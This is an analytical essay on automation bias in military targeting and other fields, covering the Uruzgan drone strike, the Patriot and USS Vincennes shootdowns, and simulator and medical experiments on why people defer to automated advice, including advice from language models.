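Overload does not seem to have been the main cause, since it would likely have made the crew miss messages more or less at random, including some about weapons. Instead, the crew noticed the messages about children and disputed them. The coordinator read them aloud, the sensor operator swore at them, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the screeners reported a possible weapon, the pilot passed it on without complaint.

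The crew also had some attention to spare. Over more than two hours, its members repeatedly discussed whether one of the SUVs was a Chevrolet, a Jeep, a Suzuki or a Ford. Gregory suggests that they could see the vehicles more clearly than the passengers and found them more familiar. They could have used some of that time to ask whether a group with children in it might be families.

One of McHale's investigators found 19 passages in the transcript that suggested the crew was predisposed to confirm the vehicles as a target, and 13 in which it altered the screeners' assessments to match. The report concluded that the crew's "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use lethal force, had distorted its reporting. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes the report's finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force. The transcript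 supports this. As the vehicles struggled across a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown. When the passengers stopped to pray, the sensor operator took it as proof that they were Taliban.

The squadron's commander objected that his crew had grumbled only among themselves, and that the pilot's radio calls were professional. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the call about human shields, which the pilot made without consulting the screeners. The commander had better evidence for his claim that the air controller had started it. Within three minutes of the Predator finding the vehicles, the controller had radioed that his team needed to destroy them and everyone associated with them. Gregory thinks both sides had a point, because others had already described the vehicles as a threat, and the crew took up that description and strengthened it.

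McHale blamed command posts as well as the crew. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes his criticism that the posts failed to give the captain the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. He recommended reprimands or lesser admonishments for six Army officers. The US Air Force (2010) summarised his findings that June, listing problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

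Overload may still have made the bias worse. A person with too much to read has to choose what to attend to, and is likely to choose whatever supports their existing view. The lawyer in Kandahar saw much the same material as the crew and judged it correctly within about half an hour. He may have done better because he had less to handle, with no aircraft to fly and no frightened soldiers on the radio. But it was also his job to ask whether the law allowed an attack, whereas the crew had spent the morning looking for evidence that would permit one. We therefore can't tell from his example whether overload or bias better explains the crew's mistake. Counting the crew's messages minute by minute might help, but that would require the missing chat log.

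The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the crew was overloaded, it needed fewer conversations and more time, but if its members had already decided what they were looking at, more time would only have given them longer to search for a weapon. The anonymous officer's advice to slow down is hard to reconcile with the record, because the captain did wait for hours and McHale praised his patience. He did not have the screeners' opinion that the vehicles were leaving, which the crew had received in one short sentence.

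In Holder's alternative reading, the crew was mainly trying to make a strike permissible. The rules of engagement allowed the captain to attack in anticipation if he identified "hostile intent". In practice the Americans looked for weapons, men of fighting age and movement they could call tactical. Holder argues that the crew checked the video against these requirements and never seriously considered whether the passengers might be civilians. He does not claim that anyone knew they were civilians and lied about it. His reading accounts well for the crew's irritation, because the presence of a child would make a strike harder to justify, while a rifle would help justify it. The air controller said on the radio that they were trying to "work on justification". Holder acknowledges that one strike cannot show how common such behaviour is. McHale found no evidence that the strike had broken the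 law of war or the rules of engagement, although it went against the intent of the top commander's orders on limiting civilian harm.

### How much there was to watch

The crew's difficulties came from many conversations about one video feed, but the force as a whole also had far more video than before. Drew (2010), in *Military Is Awash in Data From Drones*, reported that Air Force drones had collected about 24 years' worth of video over Afghanistan and Iraq in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007. Analysts in Virginia watched every second of it live. With one person per feed, that would take 24 people on duty around the clock, or about 100 working 40-hour weeks, which a large air force could manage. But someone had watched the Uruzgan video live too, so watching all the footage doesn't ensure that analysts understand it.

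By January 2011 the Air Force's worldwide surveillance network was reviewing 1,000 hours of video, 1,000 high-altitude photographs and hundreds of hours of intercepted communications a day, according to Shanker and Richtel. They reported that intelligence from drones and other surveillance technology had grown by 1,600 per cent since September 2001. Drew's total covers only the two war zones, so the difference between it and the worldwide daily figure is not a growth rate.

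The volume of satellite imagery was also growing. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then head of the US agency that analyses it, said it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand all the commercial images he expected over the next 20 years. More recently, Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional strike, claims that human analysts cannot process data as fast as armed forces now demand. It gives no figure for the volume of data, and its claim is as much about speed as about volume.

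In the month of the Uruzgan strike, Major General Bradley Heithold, the commander of Air Force intelligence and surveillance, called automation essential to managing the volume of data, according to Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010). He asked industry for software that would let machines sort the data among themselves. The Pentagon later pursued automated image analysis through Project Maven.

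## Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

Air-defence crews were using software to sort and label targets decades before the Pentagon began Project Maven. They needed it because an incoming missile may leave a crew a minute or less to react. The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile system, and the Navy's Aegis does similar work on ships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help the crew identify them, and guide missiles to the ones the crew chooses to destroy. Both also have an automatic mode in which they can fire without a human order unless someone stops them.

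During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft that the software had wrongly classified as missiles. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's computers were correctly recording its climb. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents these as contrasting failures, with the Army biased towards the system and the Navy towards human judgement. The Vincennes inquiry supports only part of that contrast.

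### The Patriot shootings

In March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. A British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

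The crew could check very little in that time. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They could have waited, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The board also criticised the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could fit them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based software often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee.

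On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which the software identifies and ranks threats but a person has to order the launch. The operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, which is an error of commission. It is harder to judge whether this was also automation bias, because a system's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how much its warnings should be trusted. Suppose radars track 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles, and the software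 recognises every missile but mislabels one aircraft in 1,000. It is right about 99.9 per cent of the aircraft, but half of its 20 missile warnings are for friendly aircraft. The invasion had a somewhat similar imbalance, since the coalition flew large numbers of aircraft while Patriot appears to have shot down only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, issued a summary of its report on Patriot's performance. The board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed equipment that identified aircraft poorly and the lack of any means to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Operators therefore had little information with which to check the software's label. The board called the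 weakness "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

John Hawley and Anna Mares, of the Army Research Laboratory, put more weight on air-defence training, which they criticised for relying on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement. Hawley later wrote that Patriot crews had become used to reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system "without question". In his view, a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The British board similarly complained that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. Drills in which every warning is genuine reward speed and give crews no practice in spotting false alarms.

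### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, 27 minutes late on a routine flight to Dubai. The Airbus climbed along a recognised air route towards the ship. Two missiles from the Vincennes hit it about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it. All 290 people on board died.

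Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the team of US Navy officers that investigated the incident. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and the comments of two superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare the crew's reports and recollections with what Aegis had recorded.

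| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet (about 4,100 metres) | Falling in the last minute, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder replies | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Identity | A track that an operator had labelled "unknown-assumed enemy" | An Iranian F-14 fighter |

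An aircraft's transponder answers IFF queries. All aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. The sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II reply on a separate indicator, which picks up replies from whatever distance the operator sets. Intelligence reports had linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but the distance setting did not follow the plane automatically and stayed on the area near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

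The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. That response did not clear the aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft were known to use both modes, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains. Someone checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Another crew member then labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large shared display, so anyone who looked up saw the crew's guess alongside the radar data.

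One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, two crew members thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. They said they had told the officer responsible, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one.

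The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. The coordinator then began calling out that it was descending, and was reportedly shouting by the end. His own console would have shown it climbing. He may have mistaken the falling range for the altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Memory may have added to the confusion afterwards, since Fogarty traced one sailor's figure of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

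The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console, but he passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without looking at it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, relied on him in turn. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he was first warned, though Crist thought he really had less than a minute to decide.

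### Whether the crew rejected a correct identification

The Vincennes has since become an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets, that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew "rejected this output". Neither statement matches the inquiry's findings well.

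Aegis recorded an altitude and a transponder code that fitted an airliner, but Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Some of its functions could label a track automatically, but the CSET study lists the labels as friend, unknown or hostile. The section on the ship's automatic settings is blank in the published inquiry, so the inquiry does not show exactly which functions were on. The only initial label it mentions is "unknown-assumed enemy", which an operator assigned.

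The data were also inconclusive. A fighter can climb and reply in Mode III, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along airline routes. Crowe maintained that no sensor gave clear evidence that the plane was not an F-14. Still, Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Fogarty's view is the inquiry's best support for the West Point paper's wider point that distrusting or neglecting correct machine output can be deadly.

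The adviser never looked at the altitude, and the coordinator who should have read it out reported something else. The large display could not show live altitude. Investigators couldn't recover what Rogers and his closest officers had selected on their own consoles, so nobody knows exactly which figures those consoles showed. "Rejected" implies that the crew received the right answer and overruled it, but the closest thing to that was the coordinator's second query, which returned only Mode III and left him convinced that the plane was an F-14.

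The crew also trusted equipment too much at one point. The F-14 identification began with an indicator reading, which people accepted without establishing which aircraft had sent the reply. This error looks more like automation bias than algorithm aversion, although the operator's incorrect setting contributed to it.

The 2026 West Point paper says the crew rejected the data, and cites only the 2024 CSET study for its account. The CSET study says more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Both say Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, for which the CSET study cites a 2018 magazine article, not the inquiry.

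Most of the recommended equipment changes were meant to make Aegis data easier to read. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large display and to find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the system to separate crucial information from the rest. If sailors had seen a correct identification and refused to believe it, the Navy would instead have needed to teach them to trust Aegis. Crist thought the final, mistaken report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that a correct altitude would have changed the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

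### Doctrine, default settings and training

Kahn and colleagues compare the two services because their equipment is so similar. Both systems let a crew identify every track by hand or leave identification to the software, and both offer semi-automatic and automatic firing. The services differ in which of these modes they prefer.

Under the Army's 2002 manual, automatic engagement was the default for Patriot crews because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. The choice of default matters most when an operator is still undecided as time runs out, because the system then fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Holding fire protects an airliner but could get a battery destroyed in a real attack. Semi-automatic mode alone did not save the aircraft in 2003, however, because doctrine and drills had taught operators to approve launches quickly. Kahn and colleagues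 add that crews had reason for confidence after Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, although independent analysts have long disputed how many missiles it hit.

The Navy divides the work among several qualified sailors, who can identify aircraft manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. As evidence of the Navy's scepticism, the CSET study quotes a 1991 training manual that warns of faulty IFF equipment and advises getting as many friendly aircraft as possible to examine an unknown contact. That manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned, and its warning might have been a response to it. The manual also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF reply, so a crew that was sceptical of its equipment could still be quick to fire.

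Having more people involved did not give Rogers more independent checks. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it was not clear they had reached that conclusion independently. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the usual coordinating post and, Crist thought, removed a double check. The adviser trusted his colleagues much as Patriot operators trusted their software, and in both cases the person who could have stopped the attack accepted the identification passed up to them.

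Training had a similar gap in both services. The Navy had sent the Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, so the ship missed two exercises that usually came before such a deployment. Its crew had practised against missiles, small boats and simulated terrorist aircraft. At least one exercise required them to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic, but Fogarty wanted the Navy to do this more systematically. He suggested flying some target drones like airliners, with the proper transponder codes, close to simulated enemies, so that crews would have to practise holding fire as well as shooting. Similar training would have suited Patriot crews who had never learned to recognise a false alarm.

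### How much the comparison can establish

Three Patriot incidents and one airliner shootdown are too few to measure how often either approach fails. Both services have used these systems for decades, mostly without such disasters. The CSET study does not compare error rates.

The missions also differed. To the Patriot crew, the Tornado appeared to be a missile aimed at their own radar, and they had about a minute to respond. The Vincennes crew had several minutes, but they were also in a gun battle, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. These differences could explain much of what Kahn and colleagues attribute to doctrine. A fairer test would give similar crews the same system and targets, and change only the default mode or the training. Simulator experiments can come closer to this than a comparison of two wars fifteen years apart.

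The investigators had interests of their own. According to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), the acting head of Pentagon acquisition, whose office was responsible for buying weapons, co-sponsored the Patriot study. The study's report called Patriot a "substantial success" but blamed both the machine and the operators, which makes its criticisms more believable.

The Navy had more to protect. Its leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would damage the reputation of Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The experts who analysed the tapes came from a Navy weapons centre, and the head of its Aegis office led them. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, attributed much of the failure to stress, and recommended no discipline. Crist issued one officer a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered Crist to withdraw it.

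Fogarty was still willing to contradict the Pentagon. Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and Fogarty's inquiry found both claims wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crew members on the Sides also remembered a climbing aircraft that replied in Mode III, so the tapes are not the only evidence of its altitude and transponder code.

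## Simulator experiments on why people defer to automated advice

In a simulator, experimenters decide in advance when the automated advice will be wrong, so they do not have to reconstruct events afterward as the Patriot and Vincennes investigators did. They can also run the same events without the automation to see which errors people would have made anyway.

### The engine-fire checklist

An electronic checklist can keep track of steps that a pilot has skipped, which seemed useful because US accident investigators had cited misused checklists in several crashes. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) used a flight simulation to study how such systems affect decisions. One engine was on fire, and the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the other one, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. According to *What is Wrong With Automation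 Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper that draws on the experiments, 75 per cent of the pilots followed the advice, compared with 25 per cent who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Some pilots therefore chose the wrong engine without any automated prompt, and only the difference of 50 percentage points can count as an effect of the automation. That is a large gap, but percentages alone don't show how much of it could be chance, since 75 per cent could mean just three crews out of four.

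### An aid that was usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to help them monitor a simulated flight with people who did not. The sample was 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

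Each student flew eight flights lasting just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and displayed what to press. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

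| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 that the monitor failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which the monitor gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 followed | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Students with the monitor missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time, so fatigue or boredom can't explain the difference. Students with the monitor also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one student resisted all six, and 23 per cent followed every one.

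Students aided by the monitor did better overall than those without it. The published summary emphasises that people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events that the monitor missed. The aided students' total was almost the same as the monitor's score of 88 out of 100. They corrected between five and six of its twelve failures and got about five events wrong when it was right, so adding a person to the monitor gained less than one correct response in 100.

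That result is a problem for any procedure that relies on a person to correct the software. These students would have scored lower without the software, so it may still be worth having, but doing better with it doesn't necessarily mean that people are catching its mistakes.

### Information or a recommendation

Several experiments have tested whether people follow wrong advice more readily when the software recommends an action than when it only describes the situation.

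Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with simulated ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid only identified where the ice was, while a more advanced version also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response. Many pilots followed the wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

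In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a simulated military command task to compare software that only organised information with three versions that supported the decision itself. Every kind of support improved performance when it was accurate. When it was inaccurate, people made less accurate decisions than those working unaided, and the drop was largest when the software recommended a single best course of action.

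Contrary to their expectations, Manzey and colleagues found that more automated aids did not make automation bias worse. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed repairs, and the most advanced also carried out the repairs once the student confirmed them. Automation bias appeared with all three. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Lorenz and colleagues even found that people checked a diagnosis more carefully when the system would act on it unless they objected. But those participants had a fixed period in which to object, so they may have checked more because they had the time.

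Giving reviewers plain information instead of recommendations might therefore help them, but the evidence is mixed. Software that mislabels a lorry can mislead an analyst even if it never recommends a strike.

### Saving effort

In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer who had studied software for redirecting missiles in flight, defined automation bias as occurring when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" after accepting a computer's solution. Her definition covers two different behaviours. An analyst might fail to search, for example by never opening last week's images, or might see an ambulance in them and still approve the target. Manzey and colleagues add a third behaviour, in which a person looks at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

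The distinction affects which remedies might help. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it treats errors with different causes as a single fault, which organisations then tend to try to fix with training or new procedures.

Many errors seem to occur because checking takes work and people tend to rely on the machine's answer instead. Skitka tested this by removing the need to check. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They made 18 choices, and each time she told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most chose the more reliable source, and they divided about evenly when the two were equally reliable. On average they favoured neither source, which suggests that they did not inherently trust computers more than gauges. Skitka concluded that people in her flight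 simulations had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they showed.

A written scenario leaves out the joystick, the time limit and everything else that makes checking hard. The average also hid individual differences, since some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. But experiments that recorded what people looked at support Skitka's conclusion. Manzey and colleagues describe two in which participants supervising a life-support system received a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. In one experiment 21 per cent followed it, and in the other 75 per cent did. Those who followed it had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority of the participants who checked all the necessary information followed it.

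Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found the same connection among people using software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. With the software's help, people spent a smaller share of their time looking at the relevant information. When the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. This is a correlation, and careless people might both check less and prescribe badly for other reasons. The evidence that the software reduced checking is stronger, because it comes from comparing work with and without the software.

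### Treating the machine as an authority

Some people see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this "strong" automation bias, and call following advice without checking it "weak" automation bias. They attribute the strong kind to excessive trust. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, for example, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before seeing either at work.

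Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested whether people respond differently to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. In a game, each player judged a stranger from a record of the stranger's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as an AI's. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as a human expert's.

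This result is good evidence that people sometimes give up a judgement they have already made. The players had not seen the supposed AI perform well in the game, so their deference must have come from beliefs they already held. The result is only weak evidence of how often an intelligence analyst would do the same, because predicting a stranger's move in a game is very different from identifying a building.

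People may also defer because they are unsure of themselves, in which case following a reliable system could be sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it is more than the system's performance justifies, however confident users are in their own judgment. That is the right standard, but applying it requires knowing how accurate the system is on the kind of case being judged.

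Skitka's research suggests when each explanation applies. In her early studies, where all the relevant information was easy to see, people who believed that computers made better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong instructions. When later participants had to look for the information, this belief mattered much less than attention and effort did. People can also show automation bias without a high opinion of the software. The students in the 80-person experiment thought their monitor's instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, but still followed most of the wrong ones.

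### Checking less after long reliable service

People adjust how much they rely on an automated aid after seeing how it performs. In the life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. A person who has just seen targeting software mistake a bus for a troop carrier will probably check its advice more carefully next time, and may also start rejecting good advice.

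Reviewers get fewer such lessons from better software, and each check is less likely to find an error. If checking a nomination takes ten minutes and the software is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average. At 99 per cent, finding one takes nearly 17 hours. An error would kill just as many people in either case, but a reviewer who has found nothing all week has little reason to expect one in the next nomination. The volunteers who searched pictures of luggage also missed far more tools when tools were rare, even though no machine was advising them.

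The effect on civilians depends on how far the catch rate falls. In a hypothetical example, software that is right 80 per cent of the time makes 200 wrong nominations in 1,000. Alert reviewers catch 80 per cent of these and let 40 through. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time makes ten wrong nominations, and even if complacent reviewers catch only 20 per cent of them, just eight get through. The more accurate software is still safer, although its reviewers stop two errors instead of 160.

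If the enemy starts using civilian lorries and the software's accuracy drops back to 80 per cent, reviewers used to 99 per cent may still catch only a fifth of its errors. They would then let through 160 wrong nominations, four times as many as with the original, less accurate software. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same risk in medicine. A usually reliable system may confidently give a wrong answer on a kind of case missing from its training data, which a busy doctor then does not question.

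### Sharing responsibility

Armed forces often involve several people before a strike. If one person overlooks 31 per cent of the events that a machine misses, two people watching independently would both overlook only about 10 per cent of them.

In a study of 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events (31 per cent) that the monitor failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure.

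One possible reason is that people put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three, watching for brief flashes on a screen, made more than twice as many errors as people on their own. Her co-pilots were also often looking elsewhere, because she gave each of them 75 multiplication problems to work on during the flights. Her result shows that a busy second person may add nothing, but it does not rule out that one with no other work would help.

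People can also feel that they share responsibility with the machine. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of omission and commission. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who felt personally accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create accountability as part of the experiment, it had no significant effect. Conscientiousness may lead some pilots both to feel accountable and to check more, and an organisation may not be able to produce that feeling by announcing that somebody will answer for mistakes.

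An organisation can also make deference the safer choice for its staff. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could predict whether an offender would commit another crime but still preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since people may follow a tool they know to be weak. An analyst in a targeting headquarters could likewise find it easier to approve a nomination than to explain overruling the software, and changing the analyst's opinion of the software would not solve that problem.

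### Whether people must be multitasking

Many specialists in human error think people rely too much on automation because they are doing several things at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely used review, states that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If automation bias had the same cause, a headquarters could prevent much of it by giving reviewers one screen and no other tasks.

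Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, checked this against the published experiments. They kept 40 of 890 papers, including only studies in which participants could verify the automation and could have done the task without it. They noted whether participants had been multitasking and rated how complex the automation was to verify in each task. Automation bias did appear in people who had only one task. These tasks usually involved diagnosis, such as looking for cancer in a scan, and the machine's answer was complex to verify.

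The effort needed to check automated advice varies greatly between tasks. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge. For most faults, Manzey's had to open two to four readings, and each reading stayed on the screen for ten seconds. A radiologist checking whether a mammogram shows cancer more or less has to repeat the diagnosis. Checking whether a house is a command post is probably more like checking a mammogram than a gauge, and some of the evidence may not exist.

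Lyell and Coiera suggest that automation bias depends on total mental load, which can come from one hard task or several easy ones. This is less secure than their finding about single tasks. The studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group.

A direct experiment by Lyell and other researchers, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, did not support it either. They gave 120 final-year medical students simple and complex simulated prescribing tasks, with and without interruptions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice raised errors of omission by 33.3 per cent and errors of commission by 65.8 per cent in the simple tasks, compared with no advice. The researchers had expected complexity and interruptions to increase these errors, but neither had any effect. Correct alerts sharply reduced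 prescribing errors.

The claim that automation bias needs multitasking is therefore wrong. It is less clear how much a heavier workload increases the bias. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload from the definition, because a person without time to check has not really had access to the contrary evidence. On that view, an analyst who doesn't open the second image may be showing automation bias if they had ten minutes, but not if they had ten seconds. The difference affects who is to blame, but not how much danger the building is in.

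### Advice from current AI

Most of the early experiments used simple aids that displayed an alarm or an instruction. Image-recognition software and language models can handle less clearly defined problems, and they are often right about things their users find difficult.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues, who describe the study, treat the 38 harmful changes, 7 per cent of all estimates, as strong automation bias.

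That rate is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often experts accepted a wrong answer. The experiment also didn't control for the experts' confidence in their first estimates. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. For targeting, this suggests that measuring only how often hurried reviewers make errors could understate the harm.

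A classifier might label a building "probable weapons store, 87 per cent", whereas a language model could write a fluent paragraph that mentions a delivery, an intercepted call and the owner's cousin. A reviewer then has more to check and may need a different source for every sentence, but the paragraph may feel as if somebody has already checked it. A reader can easily judge whether the story is coherent, but that does not establish whether the delivery took place.

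Some older evidence suggests that explanations can mislead in this way. Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants trusted an automated aid more after being told why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The explanation contained no evidence that the aid was accurate, but making its errors understandable seems to have been enough to raise trust.

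Direct evidence on language models comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used an advanced language model to help with diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. The trial is a better guide to current software than experiments with cockpit gauges are, but a significant effect may still be small. The trial also does not establish that fluent writing caused the bias. Testing that would require giving some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a paragraph and others the same diagnosis as a bare label.

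*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on infectious diseases, had predicted that doctors would defer to language models. It argued that invented statements are easy to overlook because people tend to accept automated output at face value. The trial supports the general direction of this prediction, which the paper based on earlier decision aids.

### Evidence from soldiers and analysts

Clinicians have also deferred to automated advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received drugs they did not need.

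Professional experience does not reliably protect people from deferring to automation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. Among the pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested, however, those with more experience made more errors of omission. Pilots also tended to "remember" readings they had expected but that never appeared, so investigators should be cautious about any operator's account of what was on the screen.

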